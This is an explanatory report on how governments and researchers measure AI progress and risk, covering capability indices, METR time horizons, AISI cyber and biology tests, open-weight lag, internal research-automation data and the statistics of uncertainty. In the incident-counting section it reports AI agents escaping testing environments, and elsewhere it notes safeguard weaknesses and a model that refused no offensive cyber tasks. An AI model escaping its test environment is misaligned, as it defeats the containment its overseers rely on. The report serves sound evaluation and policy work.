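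An index for a single subject is more useful than a general one to a regulator concerned with one danger. Epoch AI publishes separate versions of its index for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and the cybersecurity version includes tests that the general index leaves out. Safe behaviour seems harder to reduce to one number than capability. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), published by the UK's AI Security Institute, analysed eight safety benchmarks across 192 models. It took three factors to explain most of the differences: strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness and contextual harm.

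Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, sets the weights of its Intelligence Index by hand. Version 5, released in October, gives a quarter of the weight each to knowledge work, coding, science and general tests. The weights are easy to understand, but swapping in a harder test lowers every model's score, so scores from different versions can't be joined into one series. The company launched a separate Progress Index at the same time to track capability on one continuous scale.

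Version 5 also takes 60% of its weight from tests with private questions or answers. The best closed model's lead over the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, widened from 3 points to 12. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models train harder towards benchmarks, which would make public tests understate the gap. The switch to private tests may have revealed more of the gap, although the new mix of subjects could explain part of the change.

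Ho and colleagues looked for the same effect across the industry. Among benchmarks from 2024 onwards, they compared nine on which a leading developer had published results with ten on which none had. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the first group, equivalent to about two and a half months of progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring, but reporting a score isn't the same as training for the test, and practice on similar problems could raise results in both groups.

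Developers can also publish only their best results. Epoch AI limits the resulting bias by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which include poor scores as well as good ones.

### An index or a time horizon?

Time horizons have a clearer unit than the ECI. According to Nguyen and Fithian, the ECI can combine many more benchmarks because it isn't tied to an outside quantity such as human time, but this also makes its values harder to interpret. Epoch AI converts each ECI value into the scores it predicts on individual benchmarks, which helps specialists more than legislators.

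ECI scores can be converted only roughly into METR's time horizons. When the ECI began, a gain of 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 155, 5 points above GPT-5, which would predict a horizon of about 6 hours. METR measured 12 hours, although the wide interval around that estimate includes 6.

The ECI places Claude Opus 4.6 much more precisely than METR does. The model's 90% interval on the ECI runs from 153.3 to 156.6, which is less than three months of progress at 14 points a year, while METR's 95% interval covers almost 16 months at its own rate. This comparison somewhat overstates the ECI's advantage, because its interval leaves out uncertainty from the choice of benchmarks. The ECI also costs little to update, since it reuses existing results.

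An index resists saturation only while people keep writing harder tests and enough models get middling scores on both the old and the new ones. If a model scored above 90% on nearly everything, it would fail the ECI's entry rule and get no score, whereas METR's formula would still produce a horizon, possibly a very inaccurate one. A missing score is safer for a regulator than an inaccurate one, provided the rules don't treat an unscored model as below the threshold.

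## Government test series on dangerous capabilities

A general index can't show whether a model could help someone break into a computer network or misuse biology. Some governments now run their own tests for this. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, has tested frontier models since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on work with more than 30 of them. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (18 December 2025) describes the report as the institute's first public overview of how these systems are changing.

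### Cyber tasks

Most of AISI's cyber tasks are self-contained exercises in which an agent has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system. AISI sorts them by the experience a person would need. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses 70 of the institute's 96 tasks for comparisons over time:

| Level | Security experience a person would need | Tasks |
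|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Little, but a technical background | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1–3 years | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

The best models succeeded on fewer than 9% of attempts at apprentice tasks in late 2023 and on 50% two years later. A model first completed an expert task in 2025.

In the Trends Report, each model usually attempts each task ten times. AISI works out the success rate on every task and then the uncertainty of the average:

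standard error = s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the tasks' success rates and n is the number of tasks. Suppose s is 0.4, a plausible value when a model nearly always passes some tasks and nearly always fails others. With 70 tasks, the standard error is about 5 percentage points. With only the eight expert tasks it is about 14 points, so a 95% interval would extend roughly 28 points either way. More attempts at the same eight tasks would hardly narrow it, because most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks AISI happened to choose.

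AISI also uses METR's method to estimate time horizons for cyber tasks. The Trends Report gives a doubling time of about eight months, which it describes as an upper bound, but it gives no uncertainty interval. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute's internal estimate had fallen to 4.7 months by February 2026. At that rate, time horizons would grow by a factor of 5.9 a year, rather than 2.8. Some of the difference may come from the starting date, since the first estimate uses models from early 2023 onwards and the second uses only those since late 2024.

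The newer estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. This range shows that the trend doesn't depend on any single model, but it isn't a confidence interval, because it doesn't account for uncertainty about the tasks or how long they take humans. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest.

The suite then ran out of hard tasks, much as METR's did. Only six tasks take people eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview passed all six on every attempt, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed five of them every time.

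Both models managed this under a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, which AISI keeps so it can compare models over time. Without the limit, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a time horizon. The institute accepts that results under the limit understate what models can do. They probably understate the growth rate too, since newer models gain more from extra tokens. Better scaffolds also help, and two weeks of work on its scaffold raised the score of AISI's agent by nearly 10 points. An official can therefore use these results to show that a model is at least this capable, but not that it is safe.

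AISI tests longer attacks on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent has to work through in many steps. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview first completed it in April 2026. A newer version of the same model completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and also finished a second range that no model had solved before. If a series recorded only the model's name, readers could not tell which version produced a result.

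AISI has since built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models solved the hardest range, Zero Energy, in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately plant a way in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the technical report, adds that the network's design had been through a security review. Ranges resemble real attacks more closely than short exercises do, but they are poorly suited to tracking progress over time. There are few of them, and a range can go from never solved to always solved between one model and the next. Such a jump shows that frontier models have passed that level of difficulty, but not by how much.

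### Biology and chemistry

AISI has two private question sets, one for biology and one for chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions. They cover experiment design, laboratory techniques and general knowledge. People with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% on the biology questions and 48% on the chemistry questions, and AISI reports each model's score relative to these human scores.

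In biology, models scored 40% below the experts in 2022 (a raw score of about 23%) and 60% above them in 2025 (about 61%). Scores relative to experts are easy to understand, but their maximum differs by subject. A perfect score would be 163% above the experts in biology and 108% above them in chemistry, so the lines for the two subjects would separate near the top even if models answered every question correctly. On questions about why an experiment has gone wrong, the best models score almost 90% above the experts' 44%, which is already more than 80% of the available marks.

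In another test, models write protocols, which are step-by-step instructions for laboratory work. AI graders mark them out of ten, and a mark below five means something essential is missing. Models began to pass in late 2024. AISI checked the marks by having some protocols carried out in a laboratory.

The most direct evidence comes from a trial with people. Non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol as those who had only the internet, with an interval from 2.8 to 7.9. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, this would mean that 34% of the AI group did. A trial like this measures what a person can do with a model, which is what a regulator most wants to know. But recruiting and supervising people for every new release would be slow, so question sets are likely to remain the basis of the series.

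AISI withholds the method for its high-risk tasks and doesn't name models or companies in the Trends Report. As a result, outsiders can't match the report's data points to METR's or Epoch AI's, and officials can't use them to decide whether a particular model needs attention. AISI's later cyber posts do name models. AISI also tests companies' safeguards and found weaknesses in every system it examined, though finding them took far more expert effort in some systems than in others. These results depend on the testers' skill, so they are harder to compare from year to year.

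### American evaluations

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, publishes reports on individual models. Its assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, compares the model with others in mathematics, software engineering, science and cyber. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 probably had the highest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, but was "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". An earlier report, from September 2025, compared DeepSeek models with American ones on 19 benchmarks.

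These are single reports, not yet a measurement series. Each covers one developer's models at one moment, using comparison models and tests chosen for that report. Readers can compare results across reports only where the same test was run with the same settings. CAISI could create a series with fairly little extra work by running a fixed core of tests on every model it examines, adding whatever else each report needs, and publishing the core results together. It would have to include leading American models each time, because a series made up mostly of Chinese models would track progress behind the frontier rather than the frontier itself.

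### The OECD's levels

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, first published its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025. They have nine scales for abilities such as language, problem solving, creativity and vision. Each scale has five levels, defined by written descriptions rather than numerical scores, and the fifth corresponds to full human ability. In the first edition, the best systems were at level 3 for language and level 2 for problem solving.

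A minister can understand a level's description without knowing about benchmarks. The description can also outlast the tests behind it, because experts can use new evidence to judge whether systems meet the same standard. Readers are also unlikely to assume that the step from level 2 to level 3 equals the step from level 3 to level 4, the mistake Lewis warns against with capability indices.

But levels can't show the changes that happen within them. If yearly ratings were 3, 3 and 4, a reader couldn't tell steady progress from a sudden jump or calculate a doubling time for a forecast. Experts may also disagree about a system near the boundary between two levels, where the rating matters most. None of the nine scales covers a specific danger such as cyberattack. AISI's cyber tests keep much of the benefit of levels by combining them with percentages. In a result such as "50% of apprentice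 tasks", most people understand the level, and the percentage can change every few months.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Governments also want to know when a capability that only a few companies control will become available to anyone. To estimate this, researchers measure how long open models lag behind the best closed ones, as in the figure given earlier for Kimi K3. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed like Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on AISI's short cyber tasks. On The Last Ones, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

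In October, Barry used Epoch AI's cybersecurity index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and found that the successor model, GLM-5.3, scored as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The lag in general capability is shorter. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December.

| What the tests cover | Lag | Source |
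|---|---|---|
| General capability, since January 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| General capability, December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Short cyber tasks, July 2026 | 4 months | AISI |
| Cyber ranges, July 2026 | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| Cybersecurity index, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Barry |

AISI had noticed a similar spread in 2025, with a lag of four months on a general index and up to eight on METR's tasks. It suggested that developers of open-weight models may tune them more heavily to popular benchmarks, or that the models may struggle more with long tasks. Either would fit the longer lag on the ranges. A defence agency should use the cyber figures, since the general ones would understate how much time it has.

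A lag in months is easy to act on, but the same lag means a larger gap in ability when the frontier advances faster. A model eight months behind has half the leader's time horizon if the frontier horizon doubles every eight months, and so does a model four months behind if it doubles every four. The fall in the lag that AISI measured, from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026, therefore doesn't by itself show that open-weight models came closer to the frontier in ability. The lag also grows by a day every day until the next open-weight release.

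AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found in December that the gap between open-weight and closed models had broadly held. On three new ranges, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released in November, matched a closed model released about five months earlier, in June.

### From capability to risk

The release of those weights raised the risk because anyone could now run a copy that Moonshot cannot monitor or withdraw. A chart of frontier capability would not show this increase, because closed models could already do the same things.

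A rough formula separates the parts:

expected harm = attempts × chance of getting past safeguards × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose people make 1,000 attempts a year to misuse a model, safeguards stop 95% of them, and half of the remaining 50 succeed, giving 25 successful attacks. If the weights become public and the safeguards stop nothing, the number rises to 500, even though the model's capability hasn't changed. If defenders then fix enough weaknesses to cut the success rate from 50% to 5%, the number falls to 50. Capability affects only the success rate in this calculation, and that rate also depends on how vulnerable the targets are. In reality these factors affect one another, since a free, unguarded model would probably attract more attempts.

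Test results usually cover one or two of these parts. AISI switched off the cyber safeguards for its Zero Energy runs, so the results show what the models can do rather than what a member of the public could get from them. Most of its earlier ranges had no active defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks in an evaluation by SaferAI, a non-profit.

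In the UK, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is largely responsible for putting the parts together for cyber. Its *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* assesses current threats involving AI and projects them to 2028. After the Zero Energy result, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* warned that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". These are analysts' judgements rather than measurements repeated by a fixed method. A risk series would also need regular figures on the other parts, such as the best capability available without safeguards, or how long organisations take to install urgent security fixes.

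### Secret and public test items

AISI keeps its science questions private so that developers can't train on them. This matters more for a series than for a single test because the same questions have to last for years. AISI also keeps them private because some questions, or their answers, could help someone do harm.

Keeping a test secret also makes its mistakes harder to find. Outsiders find plenty of mistakes in public benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch AI had recently graded four benchmarks and judged three of them flawed, while another four provided too little information for a verdict. There's no reason to think that government test-writers don't make mistakes too. If an agency used a secret test to impose a duty on a company, the company could reasonably ask how anyone knows that the questions are sound.

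The argument for keeping tests secret is weaker in cyber than in biology, where a hazardous question stays hazardous after models have learned to answer it. Once the best models solve an artificial hacking exercise every time, an agency can usually publish the exercise without revealing much, and outsiders can then check old results.

AISI already publishes its aggregate scores and much of its method, including the number of tasks at each level, the token limit and the software framework for its cyber tests. It could also publish a table listing only each task's number, the time it takes a human, and whether the model passed. Nguyen and Fithian found the flat stretch in METR's data using little more than that. The table would let statisticians test AISI's trend in the same way without seeing the questions.

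Statisticians can't spot a wrong answer key from a table of numbers, so someone outside the agency also has to see the questions. Vetted auditors could review a random sample, rerun some of the tests and publish the error rate they find. Another government can provide a looser check with its own secret tests. AISI and CAISI both examined GLM-5.2, and both ranked it the leading open-weight model for cyber but behind the best closed models. Their agreement supports that ranking, but not a precise estimate of how far behind the model is.

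An agency can also measure whether keeping questions secret is working. For subjects where the questions are harmless to publish, it could write a large set, publish a random half and keep the other half private. If later models did much better on the public half, the difference would show how much training on published questions had inflated their scores.

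## Data from the real use of AI systems

An agency that runs tests has to choose tasks in advance that someone can mark, even if it keeps the questions secret. Data from real use show what happens when people give AI systems their own work, including vague requests and ideas that turn out to be wrong. Such data come closer to what a labour ministry, or a regulator worried about AI automating AI research, wants to know. However, the agency can't control the tasks, the users or their habits, which all change from month to month.

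### What OpenAI and Google measured

The most detailed figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), which analyses tasks that members of the company's research organisation gave to coding agents. An AI classifier judged whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If 40 tasks in 100 succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, the reported success rate is 50%, though the true rate could be from 40% to 60%.

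Those successes included tasks where a person had helped. In the four-to-eight-hour group, more than half of the successes over the preceding six months had needed at least one human intervention. A sequel, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed on 18 November. Its main figures cover tasks finished without intervention, which is closer to METR's tests, where agents work alone. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the success rate doubled between March and October on tasks of two to four hours and nearly tripled on tasks of four to eight hours.

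These rates imply rough time horizons, calculated below by placing each group at its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and drawing METR's logistic curve through the two points for each month.

| | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% | – |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% | – |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
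| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50% horizon grew somewhat more slowly than METR's, which doubles every 3.6 months, while the 80% horizon hardly grew at all. The two rates differ because the odds of success improved more on longer tasks, which flattened the curve of success against task length. The 80% figures are less reliable because they rely on extrapolation to tasks much shorter than any in the two groups.

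The overall success rate also depends on the mix of tasks. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. If researchers gave agents equal numbers of each, the overall rate would be 52%. If they delegated three monitoring tasks for every coding task, it would rise to 65.5% with no change in the agents. The rate can also fall, because researchers who trust their agents may give them harder work. OpenAI warns that changes in delegation may explain part of the trend. OpenAI could remove much of this effect by publishing success rates for each kind of task and averaging them with fixed weights.

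Google DeepMind's October *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. Some components were becoming automated, but people remained involved. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision, and some of the ratings come from Claude itself. The 26% is a share of all work, while OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on delegated work, so the two figures can't be used to rank the companies.

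Figures for agent use are easier to collect but less informative. The median OpenAI researcher's daily use, valued at list prices, rose from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October, though part of the rise may come from researchers moving to more expensive models. Grendel1209 (2026) points out in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off while agent use and lines of code rose sharply. Limited computing power could explain this, since an experiment that an agent writes in minutes still has to wait for chips to run on.

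### Naam's comparison

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the companies' data contradict the benchmark charts. Naam converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR-style time horizons and compares them with the companies' internal figures, all at 80% success. For matching models, the benchmark estimate is 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam takes Google's figure from the Gemini 4 Argon model card. For the best model from any company on 1 September, the benchmark estimate is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's.

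Dividing 26.7 hours by those ratios gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes in the table above. If Naam used the same internal figures throughout, the benchmark estimates for the matching models are between six and seven hours.

Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend would predict. The table supports this at 80% success but not at 50%, so whether the gap is growing fast depends on the success rate chosen. There is a gap at both rates, however. With METR's usual slope, an 80% horizon of 6.6 hours corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 33 hours, which is 15 times the 2 hours 13 minutes that OpenAI's data imply.

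An addendum to the essay addresses three objections, the first being that the index might not be the ideal measure. The conversion is rough, since it gave Claude Opus 4.6 only half the horizon that METR measured. It looks less accurate for the September frontier, where 26.7 hours at 80% success would mean more than 130 hours at 50%. Faisal reports a working week, or 40 hours, for the best models. By that figure, the estimate would be roughly three times too high, and the ratio would fall from 133 to about 40. The estimates for matching models fit METR's results much better, so the ratio of 33 is more credible.

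Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of its rivals. This would weaken the comparison with the September frontier, since OpenAI's researchers may not have been using the best model in the industry. The objection would not affect a comparison of matching models.

The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault that lies in someone else's system, or to make a bad idea work. METR designs its tasks to be solvable, and a person has finished most of them. If 20% of the tasks of every length at OpenAI were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed only 80% of the time. Under that assumption, counting only the possible tasks would raise October's success rates to 57.5% and about 44%, and the implied 80% horizon from 16 to 44 minutes. If Naam's figure for OpenAI rose in the same proportion, the ratio of 33 would fall to about 12.

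The two measures may also be based on people who differ in how well they know the code. METR times contractors who are new to it, and on a few real faults they took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. OpenAI's September report refers only to "a human". If its estimates assume a colleague who knows the code, a 12-minute task at OpenAI might take one of METR's contractors between one hour and three and a half. Nobody has checked, but this difference alone could account for most of the gap.

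OpenAI could find out by giving a random sample of delegated tasks to researchers working without agents, then recording how many they finished and how long they took. Until someone does this, the ratio of 33 can't be read as the amount by which benchmarks exaggerate AI's abilities. Benchmarks probably still exaggerate them to some extent. Naam argues that machine-marked tests favour clear-cut work, and METR's November results on tasks that need judgment support this. According to Newsroom America, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that the models' weakness on open-ended tasks was no surprise.

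### What the gap means for a regulator

A model's time horizon on a benchmark is a poor predictor of how much work it will complete in real use. OpenAI's agents finished only 35% of their four-to-eight-hour tasks without help, although a model with a 50% horizon of 33 hours should find a six-hour task fairly easy. An official who used the benchmark to predict when companies would hand over whole days of research would therefore expect it too early, even if the benchmark measured exactly what METR designed it to measure.

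Adding a fixed delay to the benchmark forecast wouldn't solve the problem, because the delay depends on how fast the internal horizon grows. A ratio of 33 is about five doublings. The internal horizon would reach the present benchmark level in a year and a half if it doubled every 3.6 months, in just over two years at the 50% rate in the table, and in nearly eight years at the 80% rate. A labour ministry would do better to track unaided success rates directly on a fixed mix of tasks and treat the benchmark as an early sign of which rates may rise next.

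For an agency concerned with cyberattacks, the benchmark may be the better guide. An attacker can choose the tasks that suit an agent and try again after a failure. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, 20 attempts would give an 88% chance of at least one success. A low success rate in ordinary office work is therefore weak evidence that the risk of a successful attack is low.

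### An experiment that its participants outgrew

A controlled experiment can avoid some of these problems because it assigns AI use at random. METR ran one with experienced open-source developers from February to June 2025. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task, and the developers recorded how long it took. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers thought AI had made them faster.

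METR began a second round in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together supplied more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Treating the first round's 19% increase in time and the returning developers' 18% decrease as two points on a trend line could mislead. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), a blog post, warns that people were already citing the new result as an 18% productivity boost.

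METR calls the new data an unreliable signal because the people and tasks in the experiment had changed. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people.

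Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take 10 hours each without AI and 9 with it, and two tasks that take 20 hours each without AI and 2 with it. Across all ten, AI cuts the total from 120 hours to 76, a saving of 37%. If the developer keeps the last two out of the experiment, the measured saving is 10%. As AI improves, developers will hold back more of the tasks on which it saves the most time, so the measured benefit could stay flat or fall while the real benefit grows.

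The pseudonymous blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated that AI sped up work by 6% overall but by 12% on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially. The gains may well have been larger still on tasks that developers held back from the experiment.

Many developers now start an agent on one task and work on another while they wait, so the time they record for each task no longer shows how much they get done in a day. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates, but says the data are only very weak evidence of how much larger.

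Each possible fix has a drawback. Giving everyone the same set tasks would stop developers from choosing their tasks, but the work would be less realistic. Assigning each developer to use AI for all their tasks or none would reduce the selection of tasks, but even more people might refuse to join. METR is also considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and one of its researchers has used 5,305 transcripts of its own staff's work with Claude Code to estimate an upper limit on the time saved. Whichever design an agency chose, it should publish the share of people who refused to join and the share of tasks that participants held back next to every result. A rise in either share would be a sign that the series no longer measured the same thing.

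### Counting incidents

Incident counts are the most direct series on harm, but they also depend on people's habits. In November, California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which AI agents escaped testing environments, EconoTimes reports. A regulator might want to plot such incidents every year. The number on the chart would be

recorded incidents = events × share reported

A new reporting duty or more press attention can raise the share reported without any change in the number of events. In this invented example, a reporting duty begins in the second year:

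| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 400 | 300 |
| Share reported | 10% | 50% |
| Recorded incidents | 40 | 150 |
| Hours of agent use | 1 million | 3 million |
| Recorded incidents per million hours | 40 | 50 |
| Events per million hours | 400 | 100 |

If hours of use triple, the rate of incidents per hour falls by three-quarters, and the share of incidents that gets reported rises fivefold, then recorded incidents almost quadruple while actual incidents fall by a quarter. Dividing by hours of use corrects for the growth in use but not for the change in reporting, so the recorded rate still rises by 25%. The regulator therefore needs to know both how much people use the systems and what share of incidents gets reported.

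The best measure of use depends on the type of incident. For escapes from testing environments, it would be the hours agents spend in them, preferably broken down by how much access the agents have. For misuse by the public, it would be the number of users or conversations. These figures can change quickly. Daily agent runtime per researcher at OpenAI rose elevenfold, according to The Rundown AI, so a constant risk per hour would have produced eleven times as many incidents per researcher.

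Auditors could estimate the share of incidents that are reported by searching a random sample of company logs and checking how many of the incidents they find were already on record. Another method compares two independent lists of incidents. If companies report 60 incidents, outside researchers find 50, and 20 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 60 × 50 ÷ 20, or 150. But serious incidents are more likely to appear on both lists, which makes the estimate too low.

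The regulator would also have to define an incident, since one fault that lets 80 agents out could count as one event or as 80. When reporting becomes mandatory, the regulator could publish separate counts for companies that already reported voluntarily and for incidents too serious to hide. If the total jumped while both counts stayed flat, the most likely explanation would be better reporting.

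## How to report the uncertainty of a measured trend

Sampling company logs and measuring AI capability both produce estimates with a margin of error. The margin shown on a chart usually covers only some of the ways the estimate could be wrong. METR's time horizons are a good case to study because METR publishes its data and several outsiders have reanalysed the data.

### What the published interval covers

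Six kinds of error can affect a time horizon or the trend drawn through several time horizons. Most of the error sizes below come from Barry's March note for METR.

| Source of error | In METR's interval? | Effect on recent models' 50% horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Yes | Often a factor of 2 in either direction |
| Chance differences between runs | Yes | Small, since most sets of runs agree |
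| Human times | No | Correcting for noise might cut horizons by about 30%, but any cut from 0 to 60% is possible |
| Shape of the success curve | No | Other reasonable curves give up to 35% less |
| Elicitation | No | Unknown, but poor elicitation makes a model look weaker |
| Which models are plotted | No | Changes the trend, not any one model's horizon |

Barry considers the choice of tasks the largest source of error, and the interval accounts for it. Estimates for recent models mostly stayed inside their intervals under reasonable changes to the analysis, but those intervals are very wide. Using Nguyen and Fithian's bent line moved the estimates for some older models outside their intervals.

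The choice of models affects a trend in two ways. METR warns on its chart page that readers shouldn't treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models, so the true frontier may be higher than the chart shows. A trend through record-setting models is also biased upward, because a model is more likely to count as a record when luck has raised its estimate. This bias grows as estimates get noisier.

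### How the bootstrap works

METR calculates its intervals with a bootstrap, a method that imitates drawing a new sample by resampling the data already collected. The suite has about 80 families of similar tasks, with between 1 and 20 tasks in each. For each model, the software takes these steps:

1. Draw about 80 families at random, putting each one back after drawing it. Some families come up several times, and about 37% don't come up at all.
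2. Within each drawn family, draw tasks in the same way.
3. For each drawn task, draw from the model's recorded passes and failures in the same way.
4. Recalculate the weights, fit the success curve to the new data and read off the time horizon.
5. Repeat this many times. The range that holds the middle 95% of the horizons is the interval.

The software draws whole task families first because a model that solves one task in a family will probably solve the others. This also keeps repeated runs, which usually give the same result, from making the interval too narrow.

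A bootstrap only resamples tasks METR has already written, so it can't show how a model would do on kinds of software work the suite leaves out, or on tasks longer than 30 hours.

### Why Claude Opus 4.6 got 5 to 66 hours

The suite had 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. According to Cotra, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. The upper end of the model's interval therefore depends heavily on the five tasks it never solved. If those five belong to different families, about 6% of the resampled data sets contain at most one of them. Those data sets have so few failures on long tasks that the fitted curve falls very slowly and reaches 50% far beyond the longest task in the suite.

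The lower end is more certain because the suite has many more tasks that take a few hours, and the model passed most of them. The interval is therefore lopsided, since the estimate of 12 hours is 2.3 times the lower end but the upper end is 5.5 times the estimate. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the original estimate, about 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20.

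### Levels and growth rates

An error that all the models share moves every horizon but leaves the growth rate alone, as noted earlier. To separate it from other errors, write the measured horizon of model i as

log₂ Hᵢ = a + b·tᵢ + c + eᵢ

where tᵢ is its release date in years, b is the number of doublings per year, c is the error shared by every model and eᵢ is that model's own error.

If every human time in the suite is three times too long, every horizon is too, an error of 1.6 doublings. A forecast of when models will reach a given horizon would then be off by 11 months if horizons double every seven months, and by less than six months if they double every 3.6 months. But a rule with a ten-hour threshold would apply to models whose true horizon was only 3 hours 20 minutes.

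The models' own errors do affect the growth rate, by an amount that depends on how long the series is. If these errors are independent and have a standard deviation of s doublings, then

standard error of b = s / √Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

where t̄ is the average release date. A 95% interval of a factor of 2 in either direction corresponds to an s of about 0.5. Take a series with one new model every three months and a measured growth rate of 2.8 doublings per year:

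| Length of series | Models | 95% interval for b | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 13 | 2.5 to 3.1 | 3.9 to 4.8 months |
| 6 months | 3 | 0 to 5.6 | 2.1 months to no growth at all |

The models are equally noisy in both rows, so a claim that progress has sped up in the past six months needs much more support than one about the past three years.

Some errors grow with the horizon, so they are neither shared nor random. Barry found that noise in the human times had little effect on 50% horizons before Claude Opus 4.5 but may have raised later ones substantially. An error like this changes the trend's slope. If correcting it cuts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 30%, the doubling time between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6 rises only from 4.7 to 5.0 months. Between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which are six months apart, it rises from three months to four.

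### Comparing two models

A test can distinguish two models whose intervals overlap if both models attempted the same tasks. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* concludes that METR's test can't distinguish GPT-4 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because their intervals overlap substantially even though the second model came out 15 months later and is obviously more capable. But a suite with unusually easy tasks would inflate both models' horizons, and much of that error disappears when one horizon is divided by the other.

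Suppose the interval for each of two models' horizons is a factor of 2 in either direction. The interval for the ratio of the horizons would be a factor of 2.7 in either direction if their errors were independent, and 1.6 if the errors had a correlation of 0.8. METR runs the bootstrap separately for each model, so the interval for the ratio can't be calculated from its published intervals. METR could produce it by drawing the same task families and tasks for both models in each bootstrap sample and recording the ratio. A regulator who needs to know whether a new model is more capable than an old one should ask for that interval.

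### Treating the human times as uncertain

METR's analysis treats the time a human needs for each task as exactly known, even when it comes from one person's attempt or from an estimate. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of 29 November 2026, mentioned earlier, included the uncertainty in these times when estimating the horizons and the trend, which made the intervals for the horizons 14% wider. If both sides of Claude Opus 4.6's interval widened by 14% on a logarithmic scale, the interval would run from about 4.7 to 84 hours.

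The widening is modest because independent errors combine by adding their squares. Adding an error a little over half as large as the existing one widens the interval by 14%. Random mistakes in the human times also partly cancel across many tasks.

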